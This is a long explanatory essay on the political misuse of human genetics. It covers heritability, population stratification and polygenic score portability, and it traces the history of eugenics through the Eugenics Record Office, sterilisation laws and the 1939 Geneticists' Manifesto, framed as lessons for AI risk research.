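# How human genetics has dealt with the political misuse of its research, and what AI safety research can learn

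## What capture and misuse of research mean, and the genetics behind the disputes

Human genetics is the study of inherited differences between people and of their effects. The field developed alongside eugenics, the attempt to improve a human population by controlling who has children, and political movements have drawn on its findings ever since. Its societies, journals and funders have tried many ways of dealing with this. Their experience may help younger fields in a similar position, such as AI risk research, which studies how AI systems could cause serious harm.

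In April 2026 a Harvard team led by Ali Akbari and David Reich published a study of DNA from 15,836 ancient people of West Eurasia. Among other findings, they reported that combinations of gene variants which predict cognitive test scores in living people had become more common over ten thousand years. *Race Realism vs. 15,836 Ancient Genomes* (Anthropology.net, 2026) recounts that in September 2024, nine days after an earlier draft of the study became public, Emil Kirkegaard wrote in the online magazine *Aporia* that "the hunter-gatherers were apparently much duller than the farmers".

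### Four things that are easy to confuse

Kirkegaard's sentence is an example of appropriation, in which outsiders use a field's findings for a political end that the findings do not support or that the authors reject. Another example is the 2022 Buffalo gunman's use of genetic studies, which *Towards unified best practices in behavioural and social science genetics* (Straub, Harerimana and colleagues) lists among the documented harms.

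A field is captured from within when the people who run it hold the ideology themselves and choose questions, accept answers and word results to fit it. Many leading geneticists of the early twentieth century were eugenicists who worked this way. A state can also impose a doctrine on scientists who do not believe it, as the Soviet government did when it backed the agronomist Trofim Lysenko against genetics. Researchers who fear misuse can overcorrect by avoiding work that is true or useful, or by blurring a true result until it seems safe.

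These cases differ in who made the decision, what they believed, and whether the research itself changed. In appropriation, other people draw a political conclusion but leave the research unchanged. In capture, insiders distort the research because they agree with the political programme. In imposition, they distort it because a government threatens them. Overcorrection also comes from insiders, but ones who reject the programme and are afraid of helping it. These differences affect which safeguards can work. An FAQ document, a plain-language text that accompanies a study, might hinder appropriation, but it is no use against capture because the captured researchers would be writing it.

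Leaving a study undone is sometimes right, so calling it overcorrection also requires a judgement about what the study would have been worth. The review *Race, intelligence and genetics* (2026) cites Burt's argument that genetic scores offer social science too little to justify their political risks, and that they may also hide more important social causes. Anyone persuaded by Burt would consider avoiding such research good judgement.

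Some cases fit the descriptions of both capture and overcorrection. In 1972 the geneticist Richard Lewontin calculated that most human genetic variation lies within populations and only a little between them. By 2001 the result had become a slogan, and some people took it to mean that genetics cannot sort people by ancestry at all. A. W. F. Edwards, a Cambridge statistician who had helped invent the methods for tracing population history, replied in 2003. He called Lewontin's work "an unjustified assault on classification, which he deplored for social reasons". Edwards was accusing an antiracist programme of capturing the research from within. He also feared for a legitimate line of research, and titled his first draft "The Death Of Phylogeny", so his complaint describes overcorrection too.

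Novembre (2022), in *The background and legacy of Lewontin's apportionment of human genetic diversity*, went back to the papers and interviewed several of Lewontin's contemporaries. He thinks a political controversy over race and intelligence was probably among Lewontin's motives. But Lewontin's main figure has held up for fifty years, and Lewontin accepted that people can be sorted by ancestry. The charge of capture looks weak, because any political motive he had did not distort that figure. "Overcorrection" fairly describes what happened to the slogan, though.

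### Heritability and the two plots

Arguments about genes and groups usually start from heritability, so it is worth being exact about what it is. Take any trait that varies, such as the height of maize plants, and write each plant's height as a genetic part plus an environmental part. Heritability is the variance of the genetic part divided by the total variance:

h² = V_G / V_P

Geneticists often use a narrower version of heritability, counting only genetic effects that add together. Heritability is a ratio specific to one population in one set of environments. If every plant gets the same soil and water, heritability rises even though no gene has changed.

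In 1970, Lewontin used a thought experiment about maize to answer the psychologist Arthur Jensen, who had cited heritability within groups to argue for a genetic explanation of racial differences in school achievement. The version here uses invented numbers. A farmer sows two plots with the same mix of three seed types in equal amounts. The soil is uniform within each plot, but good in one and poor in the other.

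| | Seed type A | Seed type B | Seed type C | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good soil | 90 cm | 100 cm | 110 cm | 100 cm |
| Poor soil | 80 cm | 90 cm | 100 cm | 90 cm |

In each plot, the plants differ from the plot's mean height by −10, 0 and +10 cm, a variance of about 67. All of this variance is genetic because the soil is uniform within a plot, so heritability is 67/67 = 1, the maximum. The plots still differ by 10 cm on average, but this difference is due entirely to soil, and swapping the soils would reverse it.

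Later researchers objected that this was an extreme case. The behaviour geneticist John DeFries proposed a "between-group heritability" and a formula that links it to heritability within groups:

h²_B ≈ h²_W × (1 − t)r / ((1 − r)t)

In this formula, t is the share of the trait's variance that lies between the groups, which researchers can measure. The term r is the share of the trait's genetic variance that lies between the groups. The dispute is over the value of r, which nobody can estimate without controlling the environment.

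Schraiber and Edge (2024), in *Heritability within groups is uninformative about differences among groups*, proved that Lewontin's point is general. For two groups the between-group heritability reduces to

h²_B = δ_G² / (δ_G + δ_E)²

where δ_G is the genetic difference between the two means and δ_E the environmental one. Heritability within the groups does not appear in it anywhere. Try it on a gap of 10 cm. If soil causes the whole gap, h²_B is 0, and if genes cause the whole gap, it is 1. But suppose the taller group has a genetic *disadvantage* of 10 cm and soil that adds 20 cm. Then h²_B is (−10)²/10², which is 1 again. Even somebody who knew the between-group heritability exactly could not say which group had the genetic advantage.

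Studies of people face a further difficulty because parents pass on more than genes. *Confounding fuels misinterpretation in human genetics* (Benning, Carlson and colleagues, 2025) reanalysed a paper in which a researcher named Clark had inferred from centuries of English family records that social status is largely genetic. Clark's model attributed resemblance between relatives to genes. In his own data, though, relatives' similarity in occupational status closely matched their similarity in fathers' wealth (a correlation of 0.91). His estimate of heritability combined the effects of everything that families pass down, including money.

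### From genome-wide studies to polygenic scores

Since the 2000s geneticists have been able to look at DNA directly. In a genome-wide association study (GWAS), they read a very large number of positions where people commonly differ by one DNA letter. A person has two copies of each position, and so carries zero, one or two copies of a given variant. In a study of height, the researchers take each position separately and estimate the variant's effect as how much taller people are, on average, for each additional copy. Because so many tests will produce some impressive results by chance, researchers usually require a p-value below 5 in 100 million.

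A polygenic score combines this list of effects into one number per person. Suppose three variants have estimated effects of +0.3, −0.1 and +0.2 cm per copy. Someone with two copies of the first, one of the second and none of the third scores 0.6 − 0.1 + 0 = 0.5 cm. Real scores use thousands or millions of variants, many of them far too weak to pass the threshold alone. Barton, Hermisson and Nordborg (2019) point out in *Why structure matters* that the method comes from plant and animal breeding. Breeders have large pedigrees and well-controlled environments, and human geneticists have neither to the same degree.

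It is wrong to call the variants in such a score "genes for" the trait. Coop (2019), in *Reading tea leaves?*, explains why by imagining a GWAS of tea drinking in Britain. Some of the variants might affect taste or sensitivity to caffeine, but many would have no simple connection with tea. For example, they might make people slightly thirstier in a country where thirsty people often drink tea. The researchers would have found variants associated with tea drinking among those participants, in that environment.

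### How ancestry produces false associations

Some of the variants would not do even that much. The classic illustration of population stratification, which Barton and colleagues retell, is skill with chopsticks. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 people grew up where everyone eats with chopsticks and 100 did not, and that a variant with no effect on anything is common in the first group and rare in the second.

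| | Skilled, among carriers | Skilled, among non-carriers |
|---|---|---|
| Grew up with chopsticks | 72 of 80 (90%) | 18 of 20 (90%) |
| Did not | 2 of 20 (10%) | 8 of 80 (10%) |
| Everyone together | 74 of 100 (74%) | 26 of 100 (26%) |

Within each group, carriers are no more skilled than non-carriers, but pooling the groups makes carriers look almost three times as skilled. Any other variant that differed in frequency between the two groups would show the same spurious pattern.

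Geneticists correct for this by computing the main axes of genetic similarity in the sample and comparing people who have similar positions on them. This removes most of the problem for the strongest single associations. A score is more vulnerable because it adds up the remaining bias across many variants. If the estimated effect of each of 1,000 variants is wrong by 0.01 cm per copy, always in favour of the taller group, and that group carries on average 0.1 more copies of each, the score will show a false difference of 1 cm (1,000 × 0.01 × 0.1).

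Something similar happened with height. From 2012, several teams reported that northern Europeans have higher genetic scores for height than southern Europeans and that natural selection was responsible. One team reported a p-value of 10⁻⁷⁴, using effect sizes from sibling data that later proved to contain a technical error. Most of the studies used effect sizes from GIANT, a pooled analysis of 79 studies with 253,288 participants. *Polygenic adaptation on height is overestimated due to uncorrected stratification* (Sohail, Maier and colleagues, 2019) repeated the work with effect sizes from UK Biobank, a single study of a more uniform population, and found much smaller differences. *Reduced signal for polygenic adaptation of height in UK Biobank* (Berg, Harpak and colleagues, 2019) independently reached the same result. The GIANT and UK Biobank effect sizes agreed closely, with a genetic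 correlation of 0.94, so the error came from slight biases that were all in the same direction.

Several of the scientists who made this correction, including Reich, had worked on the earlier papers. But a 2022 study of siblings, *Within-sibship genome-wide association analyses decrease bias in estimates of direct genetic effects*, again found a signal of selection for height, about half as strong as the one in the same study's ordinary GWAS data. Sohail and colleagues had also compared ancient hunter-gatherers with early farmers, and the differences between those groups also shrank when they used effect sizes from a different source. Kirkegaard's remark relies on the same kind of comparison, for a trait much harder to measure than height.

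Comparing siblings is the best available check. They have the same parents and therefore the same ancestry, and chance decides which of a parent's two copies of a gene each child receives. *Family-GWAS reveals effects of environment and mating on genetic associations* (2025) compared effects estimated within families with ordinary estimates for 34 traits. The two did not match perfectly for 26 traits, and the correlation was below 0.75 for 13, including depression and blood pressure. Statistical adjustment cannot fully replace sibling comparisons. *Within-sibling attenuation of polygenic risk score accuracy* (2026) found that no single correction worked for every trait in UK Biobank data, and it recommends testing scores on siblings wherever possible.

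### Why scores travel badly

Even a score free of stratification loses accuracy in populations unlike the one it came from. One reason is that a GWAS mostly picks up markers, which are variants that sit near the causal variant and are usually inherited with it. How often the two occur together depends on a population's history. If 95 per cent of the chromosomes with the marker also carry the causal variant in Britain, but only 40 per cent do in another population, a marker that predicts well in Britain will predict poorly in the other population.

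A GWAS also misses variants that are rare among the people it samples. Coop notes that the variants that make European skin lighter do not account for lighter skin in East Asia, and geneticists found some of the important variants for skin color only when they began to study people in Africa. A variant's effect can also depend on the environment. A variant for sensitivity to bitter tastes may put people off tea in one country and lead them to add milk in another.

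Alemu, Young and colleagues (2025), in *Dissecting the Predictive Accuracy of Polygenic Indexes for Behavioral Phenotypes*, found that polygenic scores built in people of European ancestry lost much of their accuracy in UK Biobank participants of other ancestries.

| Ancestry of the people tested | Blood measurements | Cognition and education |
|---|---|---|
| South Asian | 65% | 43% |
| East Asian | 62% | 15% |
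| African | 36% | 12% |

Cognition and education ranked last among the categories in every group. Markers and variant frequencies explained 82 per cent of the average loss across traits for African ancestries, but only 34 per cent for East Asian and 25 per cent for South Asian ancestries. Other causes, such as differences in environment, could therefore account for much of the loss in the two Asian groups.

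Accuracy also declines gradually, with no sudden drop between racial groups. Ding and colleagues (2023), in *Polygenic scoring accuracy varies across the genetic ancestry continuum*, found that average accuracy falls almost in a straight line with genetic distance from the original sample. Among Los Angeles patients of European ancestry, the most distant tenth had accuracy 14 per cent below that of the nearest tenth, and about the same as that of the nearest tenth of Hispanic patients. But genetic distance is little help in predicting how accurate a score will be for any one person. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Three open questions in polygenic score portability*, calculated that it explains about half of one per cent of the variation in how well the score predicts an individual's height. For most of the 15 physical traits examined, a measure of neighbourhood deprivation explained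 more.

### What follows for claims about groups

Hereditarians, who hold that genes explain much of the average difference in test scores between groups, now often argue from polygenic scores. They reason that a polygenic score predicts the trait, that the average polygenic score differs between two groups, and that part of the gap in the trait must therefore be genetic.

Coop uses tea drinking to show why a difference in average polygenic scores doesn't explain a difference in behaviour between two populations. Average scores for tea drinking will differ between Britain and France whether or not genes contribute to the gap, because variant frequencies drift apart by chance in any two populations. The French might even have the stronger inborn taste for tea, with British custom more than making up the difference. A score can also predict tea drinking well within both countries and still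 explain none of the gap between them. Suppose people drink tea when they feel heavy compared with their neighbours. Variants that raise body weight would then predict tea drinking in both countries. But if everyone in one country were heavier, they wouldn't feel heavier than their neighbours, so the country would drink no more tea. Genetic effects aren't fixed either, since a change of custom can alter what a variant does.

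The same reasoning applies to real comparisons. *The language of race, ethnicity, and ancestry in human genetic research* (2021) gives the example of a Dutch and a Japanese person, who may have very different polygenic scores but very similar traits. Comparing test scores is even harder, because polygenic scores transfer worst between populations for this kind of trait, and because schooling and income vary with ancestry. A difference in average polygenic score between groups is therefore very weak evidence of a genetic difference in ability.

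This does not prove that every such difference is zero. Plant breeders can find out whether a difference is genetic by raising both strains in the same field, but nobody can do that with people. Kleman, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Tread lightly interpreting group differences in genetic risk*, show that the errors can also hide differences. When they applied a standard adjustment for ancestry to scores for skin pigmentation, it removed group differences that are certainly real. They also name traits, such as prostate cancer and kidney failure, for which researchers have found specific variants with large effects that differ greatly in frequency between populations. No comparable variants are known for behaviour. Novembre reports that many population geneticists expect any inborn group differences in behaviour to be negligible, while others think some differences are more likely than not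 and want society to prepare for them.

### Ancestry is real, and why that does not help

Commercial DNA tests can tell people where their ancestors lived, and this is compatible with Lewontin's numbers. Hereditarians often cite the tests to argue that geneticists deny the obvious. Lewontin divided human genetic diversity into 85.4 per cent within populations, 8.3 per cent between populations of the same race and 6.3 per cent between the seven races he used. Novembre illustrates the last figure: if you had to send somebody's genetic variants as a coded message, knowing the person's race would shorten the message by about 6 per cent. Skin colour is an exception, with about 91 per cent of its variation between populations, so appearance is a misleading guide to the rest of the genome.

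Edwards replied that small differences add up over many positions. Suppose 60 per cent of one population and 40 per cent of another carry a variant, counting one copy per person. About 96 per cent of the variation at that position lies within the populations, and a guess at a person's origin based on it is right 60 per cent of the time. With 100 independent variants like this, people from the first population carry about 60 and people from the second about 40, and a guess based on which side of 50 a person falls is right about 98 per cent of the time. Lewontin and Edwards were both correct, because Lewontin asked how different populations are at a typical position and Edwards asked whether all the positions together reveal where someone comes from.

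In 2002 Noah Rosenberg and colleagues found the same pattern in real data, using 377 positions in the genomes of 1,056 people from 52 populations. Between 93 and 95 per cent of the genetic variation was within populations, yet a computer program with no geographic information grouped the people largely by major world region. These groups were not the same as the races on a census form, however. The analyst chooses how many groups the program makes, and when Rosenberg's team set the number to six, the program separated out the Kalash, a small isolated community in north-western Pakistan.

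This does not support the claim about ability, because identifying ancestry and predicting a trait use genetic differences in different ways. Any difference in a variant's frequency helps identify ancestry, whatever the variant does, but predicting a trait also depends on whether the variant raises or lowers it. Suppose height-raising variants are more common in one population at 500 positions and less common at another 500, and that the frequency differences and the effects on height are all the same size. The differences then cancel, so both populations have the same average genetic height, but the 1,000 positions still easily identify ancestry. Differences would rarely cancel exactly in practice, but the accuracy of an ancestry test doesn't show how large the remaining difference is or which population it favours.

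Ancestry is also correlated with living conditions, which may explain a correlation between ancestry and a trait. Benning and colleagues give the example of asthma in the United States, where African Americans breathe more polluted air. Researchers running a careless GWAS would attribute the pollution's effect to genes. Kleman and colleagues cite a study of African Americans in which 30 diseases correlated significantly with the degree of African ancestry, and 28 of them were more common in people with more African ancestry. If genes were the cause, nearly all the correlations should not run in the same direction, because the genes for 30 different diseases would have evolved more or less independently. Poverty, discrimination and poor access to health care could easily produce that pattern.

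## Eugenics inside genetics, 1900 to 1945

Human geneticists have mistaken the effects of poverty for the effects of genes since the field began. In 1916 the American biologist Charles Davenport published family pedigrees that seemed to show that pellagra, a disease caused by a lack of niacin in the diet, was inherited. Three years later he attributed a love of the sea to a single gene because it ran in the families of naval officers. *Eugenics and Modern Biology* (Allen 2011) describes both cases. Davenport was a member of the National Academy of Sciences who had taught at Harvard and Chicago. He directed a genetics laboratory at Cold Spring Harbor for the Carnegie Institution of Washington, a wealthy private funder of science.

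Many leading geneticists shared his belief in eugenics, as the American Society of Human Genetics (ASHG), founded in 1948, has since acknowledged. Reginald Punnett of Cambridge ended an early textbook, *Mendelism* (1905), by writing that "Education is to man what manure is to the pea", meaning that schooling helps pupils but does nothing for their children. Castle (1916) called his Harvard textbook *Genetics and Eugenics*, and the press printed it three times in eight months.

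The statistician Ronald Fisher owed part of his career to the eugenics movement. *Eugenics and the Genetics Society* (Aylward, Fairbanks and colleagues, 2026) describes how Britain's Eugenics Education Society paid him £100 a year for a quarter of his working time. He wrote much of his early work in its offices, including a famous 1918 paper that divided the variation in a trait into genetic and environmental parts. Some historians read that paper as a contribution to eugenics because it attributed so little of the variation to the environment. But the method was sound, and Lionel Penrose, a later critic of eugenics, used it against the movement. Ideology influenced Fisher's choice of question, while in Davenport's work it also determined the answers.

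William Bateson, who gave genetics its name, wanted it kept separate from eugenics. In 1921 he told the eugenicists that alliances between pure and applied science were "as dangerous as those of spiders", in which one partner tends to eat the other. But he wanted to protect the young science's independence, and he thought the aims of eugenics were noble.

### What the Eugenics Record Office collected

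In 1910 Davenport persuaded Mary Harriman, a railway magnate's widow, to pay for a Eugenics Record Office at Cold Spring Harbor. Field workers interviewed families and recorded who was epileptic, musical, alcoholic or "feeble-minded", a loose label for people officials judged mentally slow. Volunteers filled in a form called the Record of Family Traits. The staff drew pedigrees from this material and indexed it on cards. The inventor Alexander Graham Bell chaired the supervising board. *To the Rescue* (1915), an admiring notice of Harriman's gift, lists the pathologist William Welch and the economist Irving Fisher as board members.

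Harriman gave the Office to the Carnegie Institution in 1918 with an endowment of $500,000, according to the DNA Learning Center's *Notes on the history of the Eugenics Record Office (2)*. In *Notes on the history of the Eugenics Record Office (6)*, the Office's staff put its total cost over 29 years at a little more than a million dollars.

The Carnegie Institution could have known about the problems with the work it was taking on. In 1913 David Heron, of the Galton Laboratory in London, had published a detailed attack on the American studies of feeble-mindedness. Allen summarises their errors. When two apparently normal parents had a feeble-minded child, the investigators assumed that both carried a hidden gene for the condition. They searched the family's history for other cases, and read feeble-mindedness into whatever descriptions of the ancestors they could find. They sometimes classed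 carriers as normal and sometimes as halfway to feeble-minded. They also claimed to have found the ratios that Mendel's laws predict when their own tables showed different ones. Heron was himself a keen eugenicist, and feared that careless work would discredit eugenics.

### Laughlin in Congress and the courts

In 1922 Harry Laughlin, the Office's superintendent, took its claims to Congress, where he appeared as an "expert eugenics agent" and blamed immigrants from southern and eastern Europe for a higher rate of crime. He compared each nationality's share of the inmates of public institutions with its share of the population, which doesn't separate heredity from poverty, age and policing. Daphne Martschenko writes in The Hastings Center's *The Alarming History Behind Trump's "Bad Genes" Comments* that his testimony played a critical role in the Immigration Act of 1924, which severely cut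 immigration from those regions. "Critical" may be too strong, since Congress had already passed a temporary quota law in 1921, but Laughlin gave a majority that already wanted restriction a scientific reason for it.

At least one geneticist, Herbert Jennings of Johns Hopkins University, objected before Congress voted. He argued in a magazine article in December 1923 that Laughlin's figures did not justify the proposed quotas. The House committee gave him a few minutes to speak the following month, and the bill passed that spring.

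Indiana passed the first compulsory sterilisation law in 1907, but the early statutes were legally weak. Laughlin drafted a model law that could survive a court challenge, and Virginia adopted a close copy in 1924. The state then chose a young woman, Carrie Buck, for a test case. Laughlin supplied an expert opinion on her heredity without having met her, and a field worker from the Record Office testified in person. The Supreme Court upheld the law in *Buck v. Bell* in 1927. American states sterilised more than 60,000 people under such laws. According to Arizona State University's account of Laughlin's career, Germany also used his model for its 1933 law, and later reviewers found that he had badly misrepresented what the Office's records could show.

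None of this changed how the laboratory described itself. While Laughlin was still on the staff, Davenport (1932) wrote in his *Annual Report of the Director of the Department of Genetics* that "This Department has always pursued genetics as a pure science".

### The arithmetic of sterilisation

By 1917 geneticists had a strong technical argument that sterilisation would hardly work. It started from the eugenicists' own assumption that feeble-mindedness is recessive, so only people with two copies of the harmful variant have the condition, and people with one copy are healthy carriers.

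Let q be the harmful variant's share of all the copies in the population, and let p = 1 − q. If people choose partners without regard to the trait, a fraction p² of them have no harmful copy, 2pq are carriers and q² have the condition. Now suppose that the state prevents everyone with the condition from having children. Only the first two groups reproduce, and half the copies that carriers pass on are harmful, so in the next generation

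q₁ = pq / (p² + 2pq) = q / (1 + q)

Turning this upside down gives 1/q₁ = 1/q + 1. Each generation of selection adds exactly one to 1/q, so after n generations

qₙ = q₀ / (1 + n q₀)

If 1 person in 100 has the condition, q₀ is 0.1 and 1/q₀ is 10. For the condition to fall to 1 in 1,000, q must fall to 0.0316, making 1/q about 31.6, which takes about 22 generations.

| People with the condition | q | Carriers for each such person | Generations since the start |
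|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.1 | 18 | 0 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.032 | 61 | 22 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.01 | 198 | 90 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.0032 | 630 | 306 |

The policy works slowly because, as the condition becomes rarer, a growing share of the harmful copies is in healthy carriers, who are not sterilised (third column). When 1 in 10,000 people have the condition, sterilising all of them removes only one harmful copy in a hundred.

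Punnett published this calculation in 1917, with help from the mathematician G. H. Hardy. Starting from an estimate of 3 feeble-minded people per 1,000, he concluded that it would take more than 250 generations, or about 8,000 years, to reduce that to 1 in 100,000. Madison Grant had promised in *The Passing of the Great Race*, published a year earlier, that sterilisation would "solve the whole question in one hundred years" (quoted by UNC Charlotte's anthropologists).

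### Why the calculation did not end eugenics

Punnett himself remained a eugenicist. As Aylward and colleagues point out, he still called a world without the feeble-minded a "most desirable goal", and took his result to mean that eugenicists needed another method. He suggested identifying the carriers and restricting their reproduction as well. In his inaugural lecture, Penrose (1946) later estimated that about two people in three carry at least one serious recessive defect, so extending Punnett's proposal to all such defects would restrict most of the population.

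In 1924 Fisher answered Punnett by presenting the same numbers differently (Aylward and McGuire, 2025, *Defective data*). Punnett had counted the generations needed for each tenfold reduction, whereas Fisher calculated the percentage reduction in each generation. If 1 in 100 people have the condition at the start, the formula takes q from 0.1 to 0.0909 in one generation, and the share of people with the condition from 1 per cent to 0.826 per cent. That is a fall of 17.4 per cent, and after three generations the fall is about 41 per cent. Both men calculated correctly, but Fisher's figure depends heavily on how common the condition is at the start. If it affects 3 in 1,000 people, the fall in the first generation is about 10 per cent, and if it affects 1 in 10,000, the fall is only 2 per cent.

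Fisher also challenged the assumption of random mating. He argued that feeble-minded people tended to marry each other, which would concentrate the harmful copies in people the policy could reach. The objection was mathematically valid, but his evidence for it came from the American psychologist Henry Goddard, whose family studies later proved to contain bias and fabrication.

Fisher's patrons, now called the Eugenics Society, distributed thousands of copies of his article in their campaign to legalise voluntary sterilisation in Britain. Fisher's defenders stress the word "voluntary", and *The outstanding scientist, R.A. Fisher* (Bodmer et al., 2021) quotes him insisting on the patient's consent. In the summer of 1930 the Society's president called the 17 per cent figure one of its "chief weapons". Then doctors who ran asylums began to reply. The psychiatrist Alfred Tredgold said that only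 about one certified patient in twenty had a certified parent, so the reduction could not exceed 5 per cent. By October, Fisher remarked that most of the campaign committee would be afraid to mention his number. He had meant it as an academic correction to Punnett and would not defend it as a forecast.

Parliament rejected the sterilisation bill in July 1931 by 167 votes to 89. Britain never passed such a law, so the harm that opponents tried to prevent did not follow. It is less clear how much credit geneticists deserve. Opponents had used Punnett's figures for years, and as late as 1928 a New Zealand newspaper was repeating his estimate that reducing a trait's frequency from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 would take 68 generations. But 130 of the 167 votes against the bill came from the Labour Party, and members doubted whether the people concerned could give real consent. Distrust of a measure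 aimed at the poor probably did more to defeat the bill than population genetics did.

Other eugenicists accepted the technical objections and carried on. In a review of Goddard's 1914 book, *Feeble-mindedness*, the editor of the *Journal of Heredity* granted that visible traits were complex but called this "a question of secondary importance". Even Jennings, who had challenged Laughlin's statistics, wrote in 1930 that preventing the feeble-minded from having children was worth doing, because each case avoided was a gain. Geneticists could use the calculation to show that a policy was slow, but that couldn't persuade anyone who thought a small reduction justified the operation, because the disagreement was about what the state may do to people.

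### How public the critics were

Thomas Hunt Morgan, who had shown that genes lie on chromosomes, was the most eminent American sceptic. In January 1915 he wrote to Davenport to withdraw from the American Genetic Association's eugenic work, complaining of reckless statements in its journal. He did so privately, saying he did not want a fuss. His public criticism came ten years later, in *Evolution and Genetics* (Morgan, 1925), a year after the Immigration Act passed. He called it "extravagant" to claim a single gene for feeble-mindedness when nobody could say where the condition began and ended. He observed that families who pass on crime and drunkenness also pass on the conditions they live in, and recommended more attention to the social causes. He was harshest about claims that whole races were genetically inferior.

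Even so, Morgan allowed that "eliminating a few of the extreme disorders" might improve humanity on average. Most of the critics kept some eugenic belief of this kind.

Raymond Pearl, a biologist at Johns Hopkins, had been a prominent supporter of eugenics. Science for the People's *The Work of Raymond Pearl* dates his support from 1910 to 1925 and argues that he afterwards pursued many of the same aims through the campaign for population control. He broke with the eugenicists in November 1927, six months after *Buck v. Bell*, in *The American Mercury*, a magazine with a wide general readership. He accused them of passing off class and race prejudice as science, in what was the most public attack by an American insider.

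Hermann Muller, who discovered that X-rays cause mutations, told the international eugenics congress in New York in 1932 that nobody could compare the genes of rich and poor while their circumstances were so unequal. Muller, a socialist, concluded that eugenics would have to wait for a fairer society. In 1935 he published a plan for such a society, in which women would volunteer to bear children by artificial insemination from outstanding men.

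Penrose rejected eugenics itself. In a 1934 essay he asked who could be entitled to decide which traits are desirable, given that a trait can be harmful in one environment and useful in another. He also had better data than his opponents. From 1931 he worked at an institution in Colchester, where he studied 1,280 patients and their families, and in 1938 he reported that "mental deficiency" had a great variety of causes, both genetic and environmental. His work helped discredit the idea of a single inherited defect. The report came out seven years after the British bill failed and five years after Germany passed its law.

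The geneticists were more timid as organisations. In 1934 a rabbit breeder named E. C. Richardson asked Britain's Genetical Society to correct the Nazi doctrine that heredity works by percentages of Jewish blood. The president, J. B. S. Haldane, a Marxist who had publicly denounced the Nazis and helped refugees, replied that "more harm would be done by splitting the society than good by protesting". Richardson then moved that the committee be allowed to state the Society's views on scientific questions of heredity in the press. His motion lost by ten votes to five. Aylward and colleagues think a statement might have made a difference. It seems unlikely to have swayed the German government, but it would have denied the Nazis the appearance of scientific consent. The Royal Anthropological Institute had already written to *The Times*, with no recorded harm to itself.

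### What the funders did

The Carnegie Institution twice sent outside scientists to inspect the Record Office in the 1930s. Allen dates the visits to 1930 and 1937, but the second was probably earlier, because the committee letter by the Columbia geneticist L. C. Dunn (1935) is catalogued with the date 3 July 1935.

The visitors found the archive mostly useless for genetics. Traits such as "personality" had no exact definition, and only a person's close friends could know about others, such as "sense of humor" and "holding a grudge". The Eugenics Archive's *Flaws in Eugenics Research* quotes the committee as saying that even hair form and eye colour were "relatively worthless" as data when an untrained observer recorded them. The committee also noted that hardly anyone had published research based on the records, and called the expensive card index futile. Dunn was kinder in his letter to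 Merriam, the president of the Carnegie Institution, crediting the archive as pioneering work from a time when hospitals kept no family histories. But he thought university laboratories could do much the same research.

Heron had made largely the same criticisms in 1913, but the people now making them had influence with the institution that funded the work.

Even then, the unit took years to close. Davenport had retired in 1934, but Laughlin stayed on. In 1936 he accepted an honorary degree from the Nazi-controlled University of Heidelberg, calling it a "very high honor" in his acceptance letter. In July 1939 the Carnegie Institution renamed the unit the Genetics Record Office. Carnegie's new president, Vannevar Bush, pushed Laughlin into retirement and closed the Office on 31 December. The reasons included the poor quality of the records, Laughlin's failing health and the embarrassment of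 his German connections, but the surviving evidence doesn't show which mattered most.

The closure achieved its purpose, since the Office never reopened. But it came fifteen years after the Immigration Act, twelve after *Buck v. Bell* and six after the German law. By then eugenicists had another source of money, the Pioneer Fund, which the textile heir Wickliffe Draper had founded in 1937 to support research on heredity and "race betterment". Laughlin was its first president. One of its first projects was distributing a Nazi film about hereditary illness to American audiences. The fund long outlived the Record Office and later paid for much of the research that hereditarians cite.

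The Rockefeller Foundation's record in Germany is worse, because it funded institutes there before their scientists helped to carry out the Nazi sterilisation programme. In the late 1920s the foundation helped to pay for a new building for the psychiatric research institute in Munich, where Ernst Rüdin studied the inheritance of mental illness. In 1932 it granted $9,000 over three years to the Kaiser Wilhelm Institute for Anthropology, Human Heredity and Eugenics in Berlin, mainly for research on twins. Rüdin later co-wrote the official commentary on the sterilisation law of 1933, and scientists from the Berlin institute advised the courts that decided who should be sterilised. Otmar von Verschuer, who led the twin research, became the institute's director in 1942 and received specimens from Auschwitz through his former assistant Josef Mengele.

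The foundation's officers could not have foreseen Auschwitz in 1932, but they knew they were paying for eugenics, which was in the Berlin institute's name. No one can show that the German law depended on American money, given how much support the idea already had among German doctors. The grants did give the institutes buildings, staff and international standing, which the new government inherited.

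By the late 1930s the foundation had changed its mind. *Race biology*, a history of the field in Scandinavia, reports that the foundation paid for an institute of human genetics in Copenhagen and advised its director, Tage Kemp, to be critical of eugenics. Kemp began to criticise it, although his institute kept "Eugenics" in its name.

### The Geneticists' Manifesto

In August 1939 geneticists from many countries met in Edinburgh for their international congress. An American news agency, Science Service, had asked some of them how the world's population could most effectively be improved genetically. Muller drafted most of the reply. Haldane, Julian Huxley and Lancelot Hogben were among the first seven signatories, and more than a dozen others added their names. *Nature* printed the reply that September, and people soon called it the Geneticists' Manifesto.

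The signatories rejected the idea that good genes belong to particular peoples or classes. They argued that nobody can judge the genetic worth of individuals while living conditions differ so much. The same confounding undermines modern comparisons between groups. Because of this problem, the signatories put social reform first and asked for economic security for parents, an end to race prejudice and legal access to birth control.

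They still wanted to improve humanity by selection. Once conditions were fair, they wanted people to guide human reproduction consciously, favouring health, intelligence and a cooperative temperament. The methods they listed included voluntary sterilisation and artificial insemination. They rejected the older movement's racism, class prejudice and use of force, but they were still eugenicists by the definition used in this history.

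The manifesto had no clear effect. Germany had already carried out most of the roughly 400,000 sterilisations it would perform under the 1933 law, and the war began before the text was in print. In the United States, where the signatories might have had more influence, states went on sterilising people for decades. Of the steps that geneticists and their funders took in these years, closing the Record Office had the clearest effect. It required only a funder willing to read an outside review and stop paying, even if eugenicists did not change their minds. If the Carnegie Institution had commissioned that review before accepting Harriman's gift in 1918, Laughlin would have gone to Congress without its backing.

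## Renamed journals, race statements and Lysenko, 1945 to 1968

After the war most geneticists wanted to separate their subject from what Germany had done in its name, but far fewer gave up eugenics. In 1948 Fisher wrote a reference for Verschuer, the twin researcher who had received specimens from Auschwitz. Aylward and colleagues quote Fisher as saying that the Nazis had "sincerely wished to benefit the German racial stock".

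*Facing Our History*, ASHG's account of its own past, describes public support for eugenics as collapsing once people learned of the Nazi crimes. Resta and Paul dispute this in *The American Society of Human Genetics Struggles to Face Its Past*. American states went on sterilising people, and eminent scientists such as Francis Crick and Linus Pauling argued for control over reproduction into the 1970s. Some of ASHG's own figures support Resta and Paul. North Carolina sterilised more people after the war than before it, and in the 1960s Black women made up 60 per cent of those it sterilised involuntarily.

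### The UNESCO statements on race

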